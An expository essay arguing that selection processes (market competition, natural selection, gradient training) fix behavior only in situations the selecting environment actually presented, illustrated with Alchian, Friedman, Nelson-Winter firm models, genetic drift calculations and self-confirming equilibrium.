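# Why selection explains behavior in the environment that did the selecting, and not in novel situations

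## What selection arguments claim about maximizing behavior

A selection argument explains how a firm, an animal or a computer program behaves by describing a process that kept it and eliminated the alternatives. Economists use such arguments to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. Biologists use them to explain why animals seem built to leave many offspring, and some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict what a trained system will pursue. In each case, the survivors can look as if they were maximizing something even if nobody calculated anything. Economists gave the argument its best-known form in two works of the early 1950s and have disagreed since about how widely it applies.

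Suppose ten lunch carts open around an office square. Each owner decides every morning how many sandwiches to make and throws away the unsold ones every evening. One owner makes 100 a day, another makes as many as sold the day before, and a third makes 80 on dry days and 30 on wet ones because a cousin used to do it that way. Three years later two carts remain, and both make about 80 sandwiches on dry days and 30 on wet ones. An economist with the square's sales records would have recommended nearly the same numbers.

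Each owner followed a *behavior rule*, which is a mapping from situations (dry, wet) to actions (80, 30). The carts went through a *selection process*, which keeps or strengthens some variants and drops others according to how they perform. The *selecting environment* is the set of days on which the carts traded, with dry and wet weather in the proportions that occurred. The two remaining carts are *as-if maximizers* of profit because they behave as a profit maximizer would, whatever produces that behavior (a spreadsheet, for example, or the cousin's habit).

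### Alchian's industry and Friedman's firm

In textbook theory, a firm expands output until the last unit costs as much to make as it brings in. By the 1940s, critics were objecting that real managers don't do this. The economist Armen Alchian argued that there was a deeper problem. When the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible outcomes, and a manager trying to "maximize profit" cannot tell from that goal alone whether to prefer a high average with a wide spread or a lower average with a narrow one. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, therefore set aside managers' intentions and looked at which firms survive. Firms that realize profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result.

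In his illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where travelers will still be moving after a while, although no traveler planned anything. If the gasoline then moves to another road, traffic will, without any traveler changing course, continue on that road instead.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a surveyor that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the others and a better chance of surviving, so the average ratio of labor to capital among the remaining firms falls anyway. Alchian said explicitly that this prediction about the surviving firms does not require any single firm to change.

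The prediction is also modest. A firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors. As Alchian remarked, somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A firm's long survival does not show that it has a good rule, either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years by luck alone.

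Milton Friedman made a stronger claim for selection. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he asked how one might predict the shots of an expert billiard player. One could predict them well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. Players do not do this, but the hypothesis predicts well because anyone who could not somehow reach roughly the same result would not be an expert player.

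Friedman argues that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and had worked out the most profitable course. Habit or chance may actually drive a firm's behavior. A firm whose behavior is consistent with maximizing returns prospers and can expand, while other firms lose resources and need outside money to keep going. A firm that does not come close to maximizing is therefore unlikely to last. "Profit maximization" can refer to a motive, a calculation, or behavior that results in maximum profit. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, the philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki reads Friedman's essay as using the selection argument as evidence only for the behavior.

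Alchian made a claim about how the mix of firms in an industry responds to its conditions, while Friedman made one about each firm that survives. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, describes Friedman's version as the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's as much milder. The difference is clearest when conditions change. If the gasoline in Alchian's story moves to a new road, the travelers on the old road run out, whereas a firm in Friedman's account is supposed to adapt to the new conditions.

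The strong claim requires more assumptions than the mild one. *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), reports that Stephen Enke supplied two of them in 1951. He argued that if competition is active and has a long run in which to work, only firms close to the optimum will earn enough to survive. Some firm must also be close to the optimum to begin with, because competition cannot select a behavior that nobody has tried. The long run can take many years. In the United States, roughly two in three of the workplaces that opened in 2013 had closed ten years later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). Owners close for many reasons besides bad decisions, though, and prices, taxes and technology may change several times in ten years.

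Even with time and competition, the best survivors need not be the maximizers. Blume and Easley report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms whose profits fluctuate at random. A firm that maximizes the expected dividends it pays its owners will keep only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt it. Other rules give better odds of long survival. Schaffer also found, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, that where firms have market power, one of them can outlast its maximizing rivals by giving up some profit in a way that hurts them more than itself.

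### Three propositions

Selection arguments tend to conflate three propositions that need different evidence. Here, *r*(*s*) is what a firm does in situation *s*, *a\**(*s*) is the most profitable action in that situation, and *E* is the environment that did the selecting.

1. Survivors did well where they were tested: in the situations in *E*, the actions *r*(*s*) earned enough, taken together, to keep the firm going against the competitors it had.
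2. Survivors behave there as if maximizing: *r*(*s*) is close to *a\**(*s*) for the situations in *E*.
3. Survivors will behave as if maximizing elsewhere: *r*(*s*) is close to *a\**(*s*) for situations outside *E* too.

Alchian's loafing runners show why doing well does not amount to maximizing. A selection argument must also identify what the survivors maximize. The biologist David Sloan Wilson accepts as-if reasoning as a normal tool of evolutionary biology, but in *A tale of two classics* (2012) he requires that the biologist have identified the right selection pressure. Someone who assumes that a foraging animal maximizes its energy intake per hour will predict wrongly if the animal is trading food against the risk of meeting a predator.

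Fiercer competition and more time make it more likely that survivors come close to maximizing in the situations where they compete. They add much less support for the claim that survivors do so in other situations, because they only add more testing of the same sort. Yet economists usually need the claim about other situations. Suppose the city starts charging the carts a dollar for every sandwich they make. The standard method is to include the charge in the profit calculation, find the new best quantity (say 70 on a dry day) and predict that the carts will make 70. The evidence from the square is that they made 80 when 80 was best. No cart in those three years traded on a taxed day, so the prediction concerns a value of *r* that selection never tested.

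A new technology or opportunity raises the same difficulty. If someone invents a machine that halves the work of making a sandwich, or a second office square opens a mile away, we can't tell from the carts' record which owners would buy the machine or move. The economist Sidney Winter objected to Friedman on these grounds, since decision rules that lead to the same choices at the old prices may lead to different choices at new ones. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Competition and Selection* (1987), Winter described the selection argument as an informal "crutch" for standard theory.

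Friedman needed the claim about new situations because he gave economics the task of making "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances," and a change in circumstances takes a firm out of the conditions in which it survived. He considered the long record of successful applications of the maximization hypothesis even more important evidence than natural selection, though he granted that this record was extremely hard to document. If the record is as good as he believed, it supports predictions about new taxes directly, and selection adds little to it. Friedman also suggested that the leaves of a tree are placed as if each leaf sought the most sunlight, but he conceded that this hypothesis presumably holds only in some class of circumstances that he did not know how to define.

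Alchian was warier about firms. He wrote that the reliability of a predicted effect of higher taxes or minimum wages depends on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand, and that an economist who expects them to converge on the new optimum "may be pushing his luck too far." Yet he affirmed in his summary that economists can predict the consequences of higher wages and taxes. The two statements are consistent if the prediction is about which firms will remain after the tax has driven others out of business. That process takes time and a supply of varied firms, and it can't be used to predict what the present firms will do next month.

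"Elsewhere" includes situations that were too rare in the selecting environment for selection to have had an effect, as well as those that were absent from it. This report calls both *novel situations*. The carts met dry weekdays about 200 times a year, so a rule that wasted 20 dollars on each of them cost its owner 4,000 dollars a year, which can put a lunch cart out of business. A transit strike that empties the square happens only once in ten years. A rule that wastes 200 dollars on that day costs an average of 20 dollars a year, too little to decide which carts survive, and in any three years the strike will probably not happen at all. For predicting behavior, the strike therefore belongs in the same category as the tax, which was absent from the selecting environment.

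Selection can shape behavior for rare events if the stakes are high enough. A single flood that ruins the owners without insurance can change the population of carts in an afternoon, although any owners who happened to be away will also survive, whether or not they were insured.

### Markets, natural selection and training

"Selection" covers processes that work quite differently. In a market, firms with losses close and profitable ones grow. Firms also copy one another and try new things while they operate, and Alchian treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. In natural selection, an animal keeps the genes it was born with, and change happens across generations. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes the usual conditions for natural selection, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin: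 individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect.

Gradient-based training, the standard way of building a neural network, adjusts the very large number of parameters in a single model, without a population or offspring. The training algorithm measures the model's error on a sample of examples, calculates which small change in each parameter would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. Each step replaces *s* with *s* − *η*∇*L*, where *s* is the list of parameters, *L* is the error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and *η* is the step size.

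Arthur counts this as selection because each step builds on the last and because parameter settings with low error persist longer, though he acknowledges that the gradient steers the variation, whereas variation in evolution is random. He does not count a sieve, which filters a fixed set of things once, as "cumulative selection", and by that standard Alchian's travelers only went through a sieve. Evolution and training are also mathematically similar. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derived one equation that describes both the change in a population's average traits and the change in a single model's parameters. In both cases, the main term is the slope of performance multiplied by a scaling factor. In natural selection that factor is the population's variation, and in training it comes from the algorithm.

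The processes also differ in how finely they shape behavior. A cart owner's bank balance combines the results of a whole year's decisions, so a good rule for dry days can make up for a bad one for wet days. Training corrects a model on many batches of examples and can shape its behavior in far more detail, but the corrections come only from the training data. Machine-learning researchers call it *distribution shift* when a model is later used in situations that differ from its training examples.

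## Winter's objection: decision rules that agree until prices change

Sidney Winter spent five years examining Friedman's argument for a doctoral dissertation at Yale, which appeared as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Studies of how businesses make decisions had already cast doubt on whether they maximize profit. Friedman answered that natural selection would produce maximizing behavior whatever those studies found. Winter built simple mathematical models of an industry to find out when that answer is right. He recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

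### Rules and actions

One of these assumptions is that something about a firm stays the same from year to year. If chance drives behavior, as Friedman allowed it might, a firm that happens to act profitably this year may act differently next year. Its profits let it grow, but its growth does not make the profitable behavior more common. The economist Edith Penrose had raised this problem against Alchian in 1952. As Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization*, Winter concluded that a selection argument must assume some lasting characteristic of firms, and proposed one that he called the firm's "rule of action".

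A firm can change its action without changing its rule. If it adds 20 percent to its average cost, it charges $12 when the cost is $10 and $18 when the cost rises to $15. Different rules can also produce the same action. Tokumaru points out that if a firm does A every time we look, we cannot tell whether its rule is "if B occurs, do A" or "if C occurs, do A". As long as B and C always occur together, the difference has no effect on the firm's profits.

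Firms survive or fail because of their actions, but they carry their rules into new conditions. In Winter's 1964 model, profitable firms reinvest their profits and grow, firms with losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry is in *selection equilibrium* when every remaining firm breaks even. (Economists count a normal return on the owners' capital as a cost, so a firm that breaks even can stay in business indefinitely.) In one of Winter's diagrams, which Tokumaru reproduces, firms using three different rules survive in equilibrium, but only one of the rules maximizes profit.

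### Two rules for using a factory

Winter later developed the argument with Richard Nelson, a colleague at the RAND Corporation. Chapter 6 of their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) contains a model of firms that differ in how they decide whether to use their capacity. The philosopher of economics Jack Vromen restated the argument in *Economic Evolution* (1995).

Ten firms make the same product, and each has machines that can produce 100 units a year. Each unit has a variable cost of $6 for labor and materials, which the firm pays only if it produces the unit. The machines cost the firm $4 a year per unit of capacity, whether or not they run.

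Some firms follow the maximizing rule, which is to produce at full capacity whenever the price is above $6. They ignore the cost of the machines because closing for the year would not avoid it. Others follow a full-cost rule, producing at full capacity if the price is at least $10, which covers labor, materials and machines, and producing nothing otherwise. A manager could easily defend this as refusing to sell at a loss.

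| Price | Output, maximizing rule | Profit, maximizing rule | Output, full-cost rule | Profit, full-cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100 | $200 | 100 | $200 |
| $10 | 100 | $0 | 100 | $0 |
| $8 | 100 | −$200 | 0 | −$400 |
| $5 | 0 | −$400 | 0 | −$400 |

At a price of $8, the maximizing firm sells its 100 units for $800, spends $600 on labor and materials, and owes $400 for the machines, so it loses $200. The full-cost firm won't sell below cost, so it sells nothing and loses the $400 it owes for the machines.

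When the price is above $10, firms earn profits and expand, which pushes the price down. When it is below $10, they lose money and contract, which pushes the price up. The industry therefore settles at $10, where both kinds of firm produce 100 units and break even. Selection at that price cannot favor one kind over the other, however long it continues. The rules also agree at every price above $10 and at prices below $6, when every firm shuts down, so neither a boom nor a collapse that deep would change this. Selection could favor one kind only if the firms spent time at prices between $6 and $10.

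### A fall in demand

Suppose that customers buy 1,000 units a year at $10, the most the ten firms can make, and would buy 200 more for each dollar off the price. A recession then cuts purchases by 600 units at every price. Customers now want 400 units at $10, 600 at $9, 800 at $8 and 1,000 at $7. The outcome depends on how many firms follow each rule.

| Firms in the industry | New price | New output | Loss of each maximizing firm | Loss of each full-cost firm |
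|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 maximizing | $7 | 1,000 | $300 | none present |
| 8 maximizing, 2 full-cost | $8 | 800 | $200 | $400 |
| 6 maximizing, 4 full-cost | $9 | 600 | $100 | $400 |

Before the recession, these three industries had identical records. An economist might know all the costs and exactly how far demand had fallen, and take the firms' survival as proof that they maximize profit. That economist would predict that in each industry the price would drop to $7 and output would stay at 1,000. But in the industry with four full-cost firms, the price drops only to $9 and output falls by 40 percent. If employment follows output, four in ten workers lose their jobs, though the economist had predicted no layoffs. Another 20 years of records from before the recession would not have improved the forecast, because the price would have been $10 throughout.

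Nelson and Winter conclude from their model that, in general, a rule (they call it a "routine" in the book) has implications for many possible conditions but has been tested under only some of them. The routines that survive have done well under the conditions that lasted. They may do badly under unfamiliar conditions, and Nelson and Winter see some reason to expect this, because selection will favor a routine that does well in common conditions even if it does worse in rare ones as a result.

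Such a trade-off appears in the example if the better rule costs money to use. Suppose a maximizing firm pays an extra $10 a year for bookkeeping that separates the cost of labor and materials from the cost of the machines. At a price of $10, the full-cost firms break even and the maximizing firms lose $10 a year. One year at a price of $8 costs a full-cost firm $200 more than a maximizing firm, which is enough to pay for 20 years of bookkeeping. If such years come less than once in 20 years, the full-cost rule is more profitable on average, and competition will tend to remove the firms that would have coped best with the recession.

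### Vromen's replies

Vromen accepts that the model is consistent but argues that it damages Friedman's position less than it seems to. The model shows only that the outcome of selection *need not* match the one in orthodox theory, not that it *does not*. Nelson and Winter assume the presence of full-cost firms. In a real industry, all of the founders may have known not to count the cost of the machines, or the price may have been around $8 for enough time to drive the full-cost firms out. Showing that actual industries contain such firms requires studying those industries.

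This is correct, and it means that the model alone cannot refute the maximization hypothesis. But Friedman had offered natural selection as a reason to believe in maximizing behavior without looking inside firms. If survival at $10 is compatible with both rules, it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other at $8. Vromen's point therefore also applies to Friedman's side, since they too would have to look inside firms to predict what happens at $8.

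Vromen also points out that the model supports Friedman at equilibrium. At $10, every surviving firm produces what a profit maximizer would, even if its managers reason badly. Friedman claimed only that firms behave *as if* they maximized, so a full-cost firm at $10 is an example in his favor. This also seems right. The model doesn't undermine the first two of the three propositions often conflated in selection arguments (survivors did well where they were tested, and they behave there as if maximizing). It removes the support for the third, which is about behavior elsewhere.

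Vromen's remaining reply comes from chapter 7 of Nelson and Winter's own book, where they study how an industry responds when market conditions change. They divide the response into three parts: firms react according to their existing rules, some search for new methods, and those whose methods suit the new conditions grow relative to the others. Added together, these parts give the standard results of orthodox theory, such as that an industry uses less of an input after the input's price rises. If a theory without maximizing firms gives the usual predictions about industries, Winter's objection may seem to make little practical difference.

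Orthodox and evolutionary economists share some predictions, such as that people will not leave hundred-dollar bills lying on the sidewalk. In his 2016 essay, Winter recommends that evolutionary economists endorse these predictions but interpret them differently. He complains that when one comes true, economists count it as a success for orthodox theory, although both theories predict it. By the same reasoning, if chapter 7 is right, the successes that Friedman relied on may show only that firms respond to losses in some way.

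The chapter also recovers less than a forecaster would want. In the recession above, the price falls in all three industries and output rises in none, so orthodox theory gets the directions right. But it does not reliably predict the size of the fall in output, which ranges from nothing to 40 percent.

### The transition and the next equilibrium

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the equilibrium that an industry eventually reaches from the transition on the way there.

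Suppose demand never recovers from the recession. At $7, $8 or $9 no firm covers its full costs, so owners stop replacing worn-out machines and some firms close. Capacity shrinks until the industry can make 400 units, and the price returns to $10. All three industries end at this price and output, and would do so even if every survivor followed the full-cost rule. An economist can therefore work out the next equilibrium from costs and demand without knowing how managers decide, as Alchian and Friedman had hoped.

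The years in between are harder to predict. Suppose each firm can lose $1,200 before it has to close. In the industry with six maximizing firms and four full-cost firms, the full-cost firms can last three years and the maximizing firms twelve. If demand recovers after two years, all ten firms survive, the price returns to $10, and the industry is no better prepared for the next recession than it was for this one. If demand stays low for more than three years, the full-cost firms disappear. Tokumaru finds the same condition in Winter's dissertation, which says that selection may remove the non-maximizing firms if the environment changes radically and the change lasts long enough, but that it is quite uncertain whether both will happen.

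A long recession also tests firms only at the prices it brings about. Some of the firms that produced at $9 may have a policy of running the factory at any price to keep their workers. At $9 they do what the maximizing firms do. At $5 they would lose $500 a year while everyone else lost $400, but that difference doesn't appear in a recession where the price never falls below $9.

An industry may also take a very long time to reach its next equilibrium. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes work by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, who fitted models of competition among organizations to the results of many empirical studies. The modeled populations approached a steady state very slowly, and weaker strategies often survived if they had gained enough of a foothold early. If prices, technology and taxes change faster than an industry can settle, it spends most of its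 time in transition, and the orthodox calculation describes an equilibrium that it never reaches.

Winter had noticed that competition can change which behavior is most profitable. When the firms that happen to take the most profitable action expand, they buy more inputs and drive up input prices, and at the new prices that action may no longer be the most profitable. A poor rule can also remain common if enough new firms enter the market using it. Tokumaru also cites a simulation by Ulrich Witt in which the profit-maximizing firms earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximizers had built almost exactly the capacity they needed and had no margin for unexpected changes in demand.

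Later theoretical work supports Friedman more on which firms survive than on where the market ends up. In a 2002 paper, Blume and Easley modeled firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings and found that, under reasonable conditions, only profit maximizers survive. But they agreed with an earlier critic, Tjalling Koopmans, who had doubted that the survival of profit maximizers would justify the usual equilibrium analysis. Koopmans argued that if economists believe in profit maximization because of selection, they should build their theories on selection rather than on the maximization "which it implies in certain circumstances."

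Friedman's best hope for the transition is that firms learn. A manager who is losing $400 a year while a competitor loses $100 may well ask what the competitor is doing, and could adopt the maximizing rule within months. Nelson and Winter allow for this by giving firms routines for changing their other routines. If most managers respond this way, the industry will soon behave as orthodox theory predicts, without any firm having to fail first. But whether they do depends on things like whether they can see their competitors' accounts and how long they tolerate losses. We can learn little about this from firms' survival at $10, because none of them had losses to react to.

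How much Winter's objection matters therefore depends on what someone wants to know. The orthodox calculation is probably good enough for a city estimating how large an industry will be 20 years after a permanent tax. A labor ministry planning for next winter's layoffs needs to know the firms' decision rules. In a 2005 passage that he quotes in the later essay, Winter wrote that a good theory should help economists tell when they can safely assume that firms maximize profit.

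### The same problem in economic statistics

Economists who estimate relationships from data had met a similar problem before Winter did. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), Trygve Haavelmo imagined a driver who records how fast a car goes on a flat road at each position of the accelerator. The table is accurate and useful for driving that car on that road. It stops working if the road climbs or a mechanic alters the engine, and the driver cannot tell from it how fast the car will then go. Haavelmo called a relationship *autonomous* to the extent that it still holds when other parts of the system change. The laws of mechanics and thermodynamics that govern the engine are far more autonomous than the driver's table.

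In the ten-firm industry, the statement "these firms make 1,000 units a year" is like the driver's table because it held only while the price stayed at $10. The statement "six firms produce at any price above $6, and four produce only at $10 or more" is more autonomous because it also holds in the recession, though it too will fail if the managers change their rules.

Robert Lucas made the best-known version of the point in 1976. Governments at the time used large statistical models of the economy to predict the effects of new policies. As Picchio explains in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, Lucas argued that such predictions will fail if the model does not account for how people will respond to the new decisions they face under the policy. The relationships in the data came from people dealing with the old policy. Macroeconomists have since tried to avoid the problem by modeling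 individuals' choices directly.

Lucas and Winter agree that a relationship can break down when conditions change, but they expect different things to replace it. Lucas's followers assume that people will work out the best response to the new policy. Winter's full-cost firms instead apply their old rule at the new price and lose $400. The usual remedy for the Lucas critique thus assumes maximization in new conditions, which selection in the old conditions cannot support. Picchio notes that many of these models contain a single "representative" agent who knows in detail how a policy will work and adapts to it at once. In the industry with six maximizing firms and four full-cost ones, a model with one representative maximizer would predict a price of $7 instead of $9.

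Friedman himself won a famous argument by examining what lay behind a relationship that had been predicting well. In the 1960s, many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a statistical relationship in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow had drawn it in 1960 from about 25 years of American data and described it as a "menu of choice" between unemployment and stable prices. A government could apparently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

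Friedman argued in his 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association that inflation could lower unemployment only temporarily. Suppose that prices have been stable and the government expands the money supply. Spending rises, and firms can sell more at higher prices. Wages rise more slowly than product prices, so labor becomes cheaper for employers. Workers think they are better paid, because they judge their wages by the prices they are used to. Firms hire more, people accept the jobs, and unemployment falls. Then workers notice that prices have risen and ask for higher wages. Employers lose the advantage of cheaper labor, and unemployment returns to about where it was while inflation continues.

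Friedman's account and the simple Phillips curve can be written as two equations that fit the same data. Let *u* be unemployment, *π* inflation and *π*ᵉ the inflation that people expect, all in percent, with made-up numbers:

- Phillips curve: *u* = 6 − 0.5*π*
- Friedman's version: *u* = 6 − 0.5(*π* − *π*ᵉ)

As long as people expect stable prices, *π*ᵉ is zero and the equations are identical. Inflation of 4 percent gives unemployment of 4 percent in both. Once people expect 4 percent inflation, the Phillips curve still gives 4 percent unemployment, but Friedman's version gives 6 percent. We cannot use data from years of stable expectations to distinguish these equations, just as we cannot use records from when the price was $10 to distinguish the two capacity rules. In the recession of 1973 to 1975, inflation and unemployment rose together, as Friedman's reasoning had implied they could.

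Picchio argues that Friedman could not have made this criticism if he had followed his own 1953 essay on methodology. In it, he told economists to judge a theory by its predictions about the things it was meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions were realistic. In 1968 the Phillips curve was predicting inflation and unemployment well, but Friedman attacked it by pointing to what workers believe about prices. A defender could have replied in Friedman's own words that he was testing the theory by the realism of its assumptions. Picchio borrows a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who asked why anyone buying a used car would rely on a test drive without looking under the hood. A car that runs well today may have a worn belt that will cause trouble next month.

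Friedman has a reasonable defense. The 1953 essay says economists should choose between theories by how well they predict, and his account predicted inflation and unemployment better than the Phillips curve did. But Friedman thought the initial effects of a new rate of inflation would last two to five years. Picchio replies that, under a strict reading of the essay, Friedman would have had to wait that long for the evidence before warning anybody.

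The charge fits the essay as most economists remember it better than it fits the full text. A later part, which Friedman added in a second draft, allows assumptions to serve as indirect evidence for a theory, and the historian of economics Kevin Hoover reads the whole essay as the work of someone looking for real causes. James Forder disputes the usual story about the Phillips curve. Picchio acknowledges this but considers it irrelevant, since economists still treat the address as a model of good work.

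Friedman had described this problem in 1953, when he wrote that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many others do too, and that the choice among them must be partly arbitrary. In 1968 he avoided an arbitrary choice by asking how workers and employers actually decide what wage to accept or offer. He used the answer to predict what they would do under a policy they had not yet experienced. The selection argument was supposed to spare economists from asking that kind of question about firms.

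## Why selection leaves behavior in unvisited situations open

Winter's two kinds of firm could behave differently at a price of $8 because the industry had never faced that price. More generally, a few lines of algebra show that no selection process determines behavior in situations that never arose while it was operating.

### Frequency times payoff

Suppose that a variant with behavior rule *r* meets situation *s* with frequency *f*(*s*) and earns *v*(*s*, *r*(*s*)) there. Its average success *W* is the sum of frequency times payoff over all the situations in the selecting environment:

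*W*(*r*) = Σ *f*(*s*) × *v*(*s*, *r*(*s*))

Take two rules, *r*₁ and *r*₂, that lead to the same action everywhere except in one situation, *z*. If we subtract one sum from the other, all the terms cancel except the one for *z*:

*W*(*r*₁) − *W*(*r*₂) = *f*(*z*) × [*v*(*z*, *r*₁(*z*)) − *v*(*z*, *r*₂(*z*))]

If *z* never occurs, *f*(*z*) is zero and so is the difference between *W*(*r*₁) and *W*(*r*₂), even if the wrong action in *z* would be fatal. When variants multiply in proportion to their success, the ratio between the two groups changes by a factor of *W*(*r*₁)/*W*(*r*₂) in each generation. Here that factor is exactly 1, so the ratio stays the same even after a million generations, apart from chance.

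Rules that act the same in every situation that occurs have identical records, even if they would act differently in situations that never occur. If there are 20 such unvisited situations with two possible actions in each, 2²⁰ rules (slightly more than a million) can tie in this way.

Selection also can correct a mismatch only after it has occurred. Steven Frank's *The Design of Adaptive Systems* (1997) illustrates this with honeybees. Returning foragers dance to recruit other bees to the flowers they found, so good patches gain bees and poor ones lose them. If the nectar moves, the bees follow only after some of them have done better than others in the new conditions. Frank concludes that selection necessarily lags behind the environment. In his extreme case, a patch that is full in one period is always empty in the next, and the colony does best if its bees avoid the patch where they last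 found nectar.

### Situations that occur, but rarely

Now suppose that *z* makes up one in 10,000 of the situations a variant meets, and that the better action there yields 50 percent more. The overall advantage is 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percent.

Luck can easily outweigh so small an advantage. In any finite population some individuals leave more offspring than others by accident, and biologists call the resulting random change *genetic drift*. Its strength depends on the *effective population size*, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift and is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals. *Molecular Population Genetics* puts the border between drift and selection at an advantage of 1/*N*ₑ, which is 0.0002 for an effective size of 5,000. Another common convention puts it at half that, 0.0001, and the advantage in the example is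 below both.

The transition from drift to selection is gradual. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* explains that drift dominates when the advantage is far below 1/*N*ₑ, selection dominates when it is far above, and both matter in between. If half the population follows each rule at the start, the probability that the better rule eventually replaces the other is, by a standard approximation, 1/(1 + e^(−*N*ₑ*s*)), where *s* now stands for the advantage. The table applies this formula to the example and to two larger populations, whose sizes come from *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals*.

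| Population | Effective size | Probability that the better rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5,000 | 56% |
| Iranian cattle | 56,000 | 94% |
| A mixed sample of sheep | 410,000 | more than 99.99% |

A situation can therefore be too rare to matter in a small population and common enough to matter in a large one.

The calculation has assumed that being ready for *z* does not reduce a variant's success elsewhere. If the ability to act well in *z* instead lowers success by 0.1 percent in every generation, because the body has to maintain extra tissue or keep making certain proteins, the loss is 20 times the benefit. Even in the population of 5,000, variants without the ability will then take over about 99 percent of the time when the two kinds start in equal numbers. Once they make up 1 percent of the population, they need roughly 10,000 generations to reach 99 percent, by which time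 selection has almost removed the behavior that would have been best in *z*.

Fitness losses of this size are realistic. According to *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, bacteria growing on a simple sugar medium make many proteins they do not need there. The most abundant of these makes up 0.6 percent of all their protein. If making it slows growth by 0.6 percent, a mutant that stops making it will double its relative abundance in 115 generations.

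An unused ability that does not reduce fitness can last much longer. Some bacteria can form tough, dormant spores in bad conditions. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* reports an estimate that, in a lineage that never needs spores, random mutations alone would take about 100 million generations to destroy this ability, or about 270,000 years for a bacterium that divides once a day. Selection can also drive the loss because the ability uses energy.

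*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* makes the same distinction for animals. In insects and related species that have lost sexual reproduction, female sexual traits seem to have shrunk more than male ones. This is probably because unused sexual traits reduce females' fitness, whereas males have become so rare that selection hardly affects their traits.

### When averages mislead

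Multiplying a situation's frequency by its payoff predicts well which variety will spread if individuals meet the rare situation at different times, but it can fail if they all meet it together. Suppose one variety of plant leaves three offspring in an ordinary year and none in a drought, while another leaves two every year. If each field has a drought one year in ten, the first variety averages 2.7 offspring a year and the second 2. If a different tenth of the fields goes dry each year, the first variety multiplies by 2.7 annually and takes over. If all the fields go dry in the same year, the first variety dies out that year and only the second is left.

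A catastrophe can thus have a much larger effect than its average harm suggests, but only after it happens and only if some variants survive. In nine years without a drought, the ratio of the fragile variety to the hardy one increases 38-fold. If the hardy variety dies out before the drought comes, the drought kills the whole population instead of selecting for hardiness.

A similar problem arises when the environment changes more slowly. In *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) point out that selection on individuals acts only on differences within a generation. If the environment stays the same for longer than a lifetime, no individual gains from being able to cope with a different one, although the population would benefit in the long term. The ability may still evolve if competing lineages persist through several environments. Rago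 and colleagues propose that it can also evolve as a by-product of inefficient short-term selection.

### Threats that nobody tests

So far, outside factors like the weather have determined how often each situation occurs. But when people deal with one another, one person's behavior often determines which situations the other meets. Game theorists have studied this closely.

In a simple game, a proposer can make a high offer, which gives both players $2, or a low offer, which gives the proposer $3 and the responder $1. The responder always accepts the high offer but may refuse the low one, and then neither gets anything. Suppose the responder plans to refuse low offers and the proposer, knowing this, makes the high one. Their plans form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no player could gain by changing only their own plan. A low offer would earn the proposer nothing, and the plan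 to refuse costs the responder nothing because no low offer arrives.

But the plan would be a mistake if a low offer arrived, because the responder would give up a dollar. Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, *subgame perfection*, which requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game, including the parts they never reach. In this game, the only outcome that meets the standard is that the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts.

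*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) instead loosens the requirements of Nash equilibrium. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's plan is the best one given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs have to be correct only about what happens in actual play. Suppose the responder would accept $1, but the proposer wrongly expects a refusal and always makes the high offer. The proposer never sees anything that contradicts this belief, whereas a Nash equilibrium would require the belief to be correct. The paper also gives conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to this theorem and repairs it with a stricter condition.

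Fudenberg and Levine apply the idea to economic policy in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009). They argue that the Lucas critique depends on the same kind of error, a false belief about something that never happens in current play.

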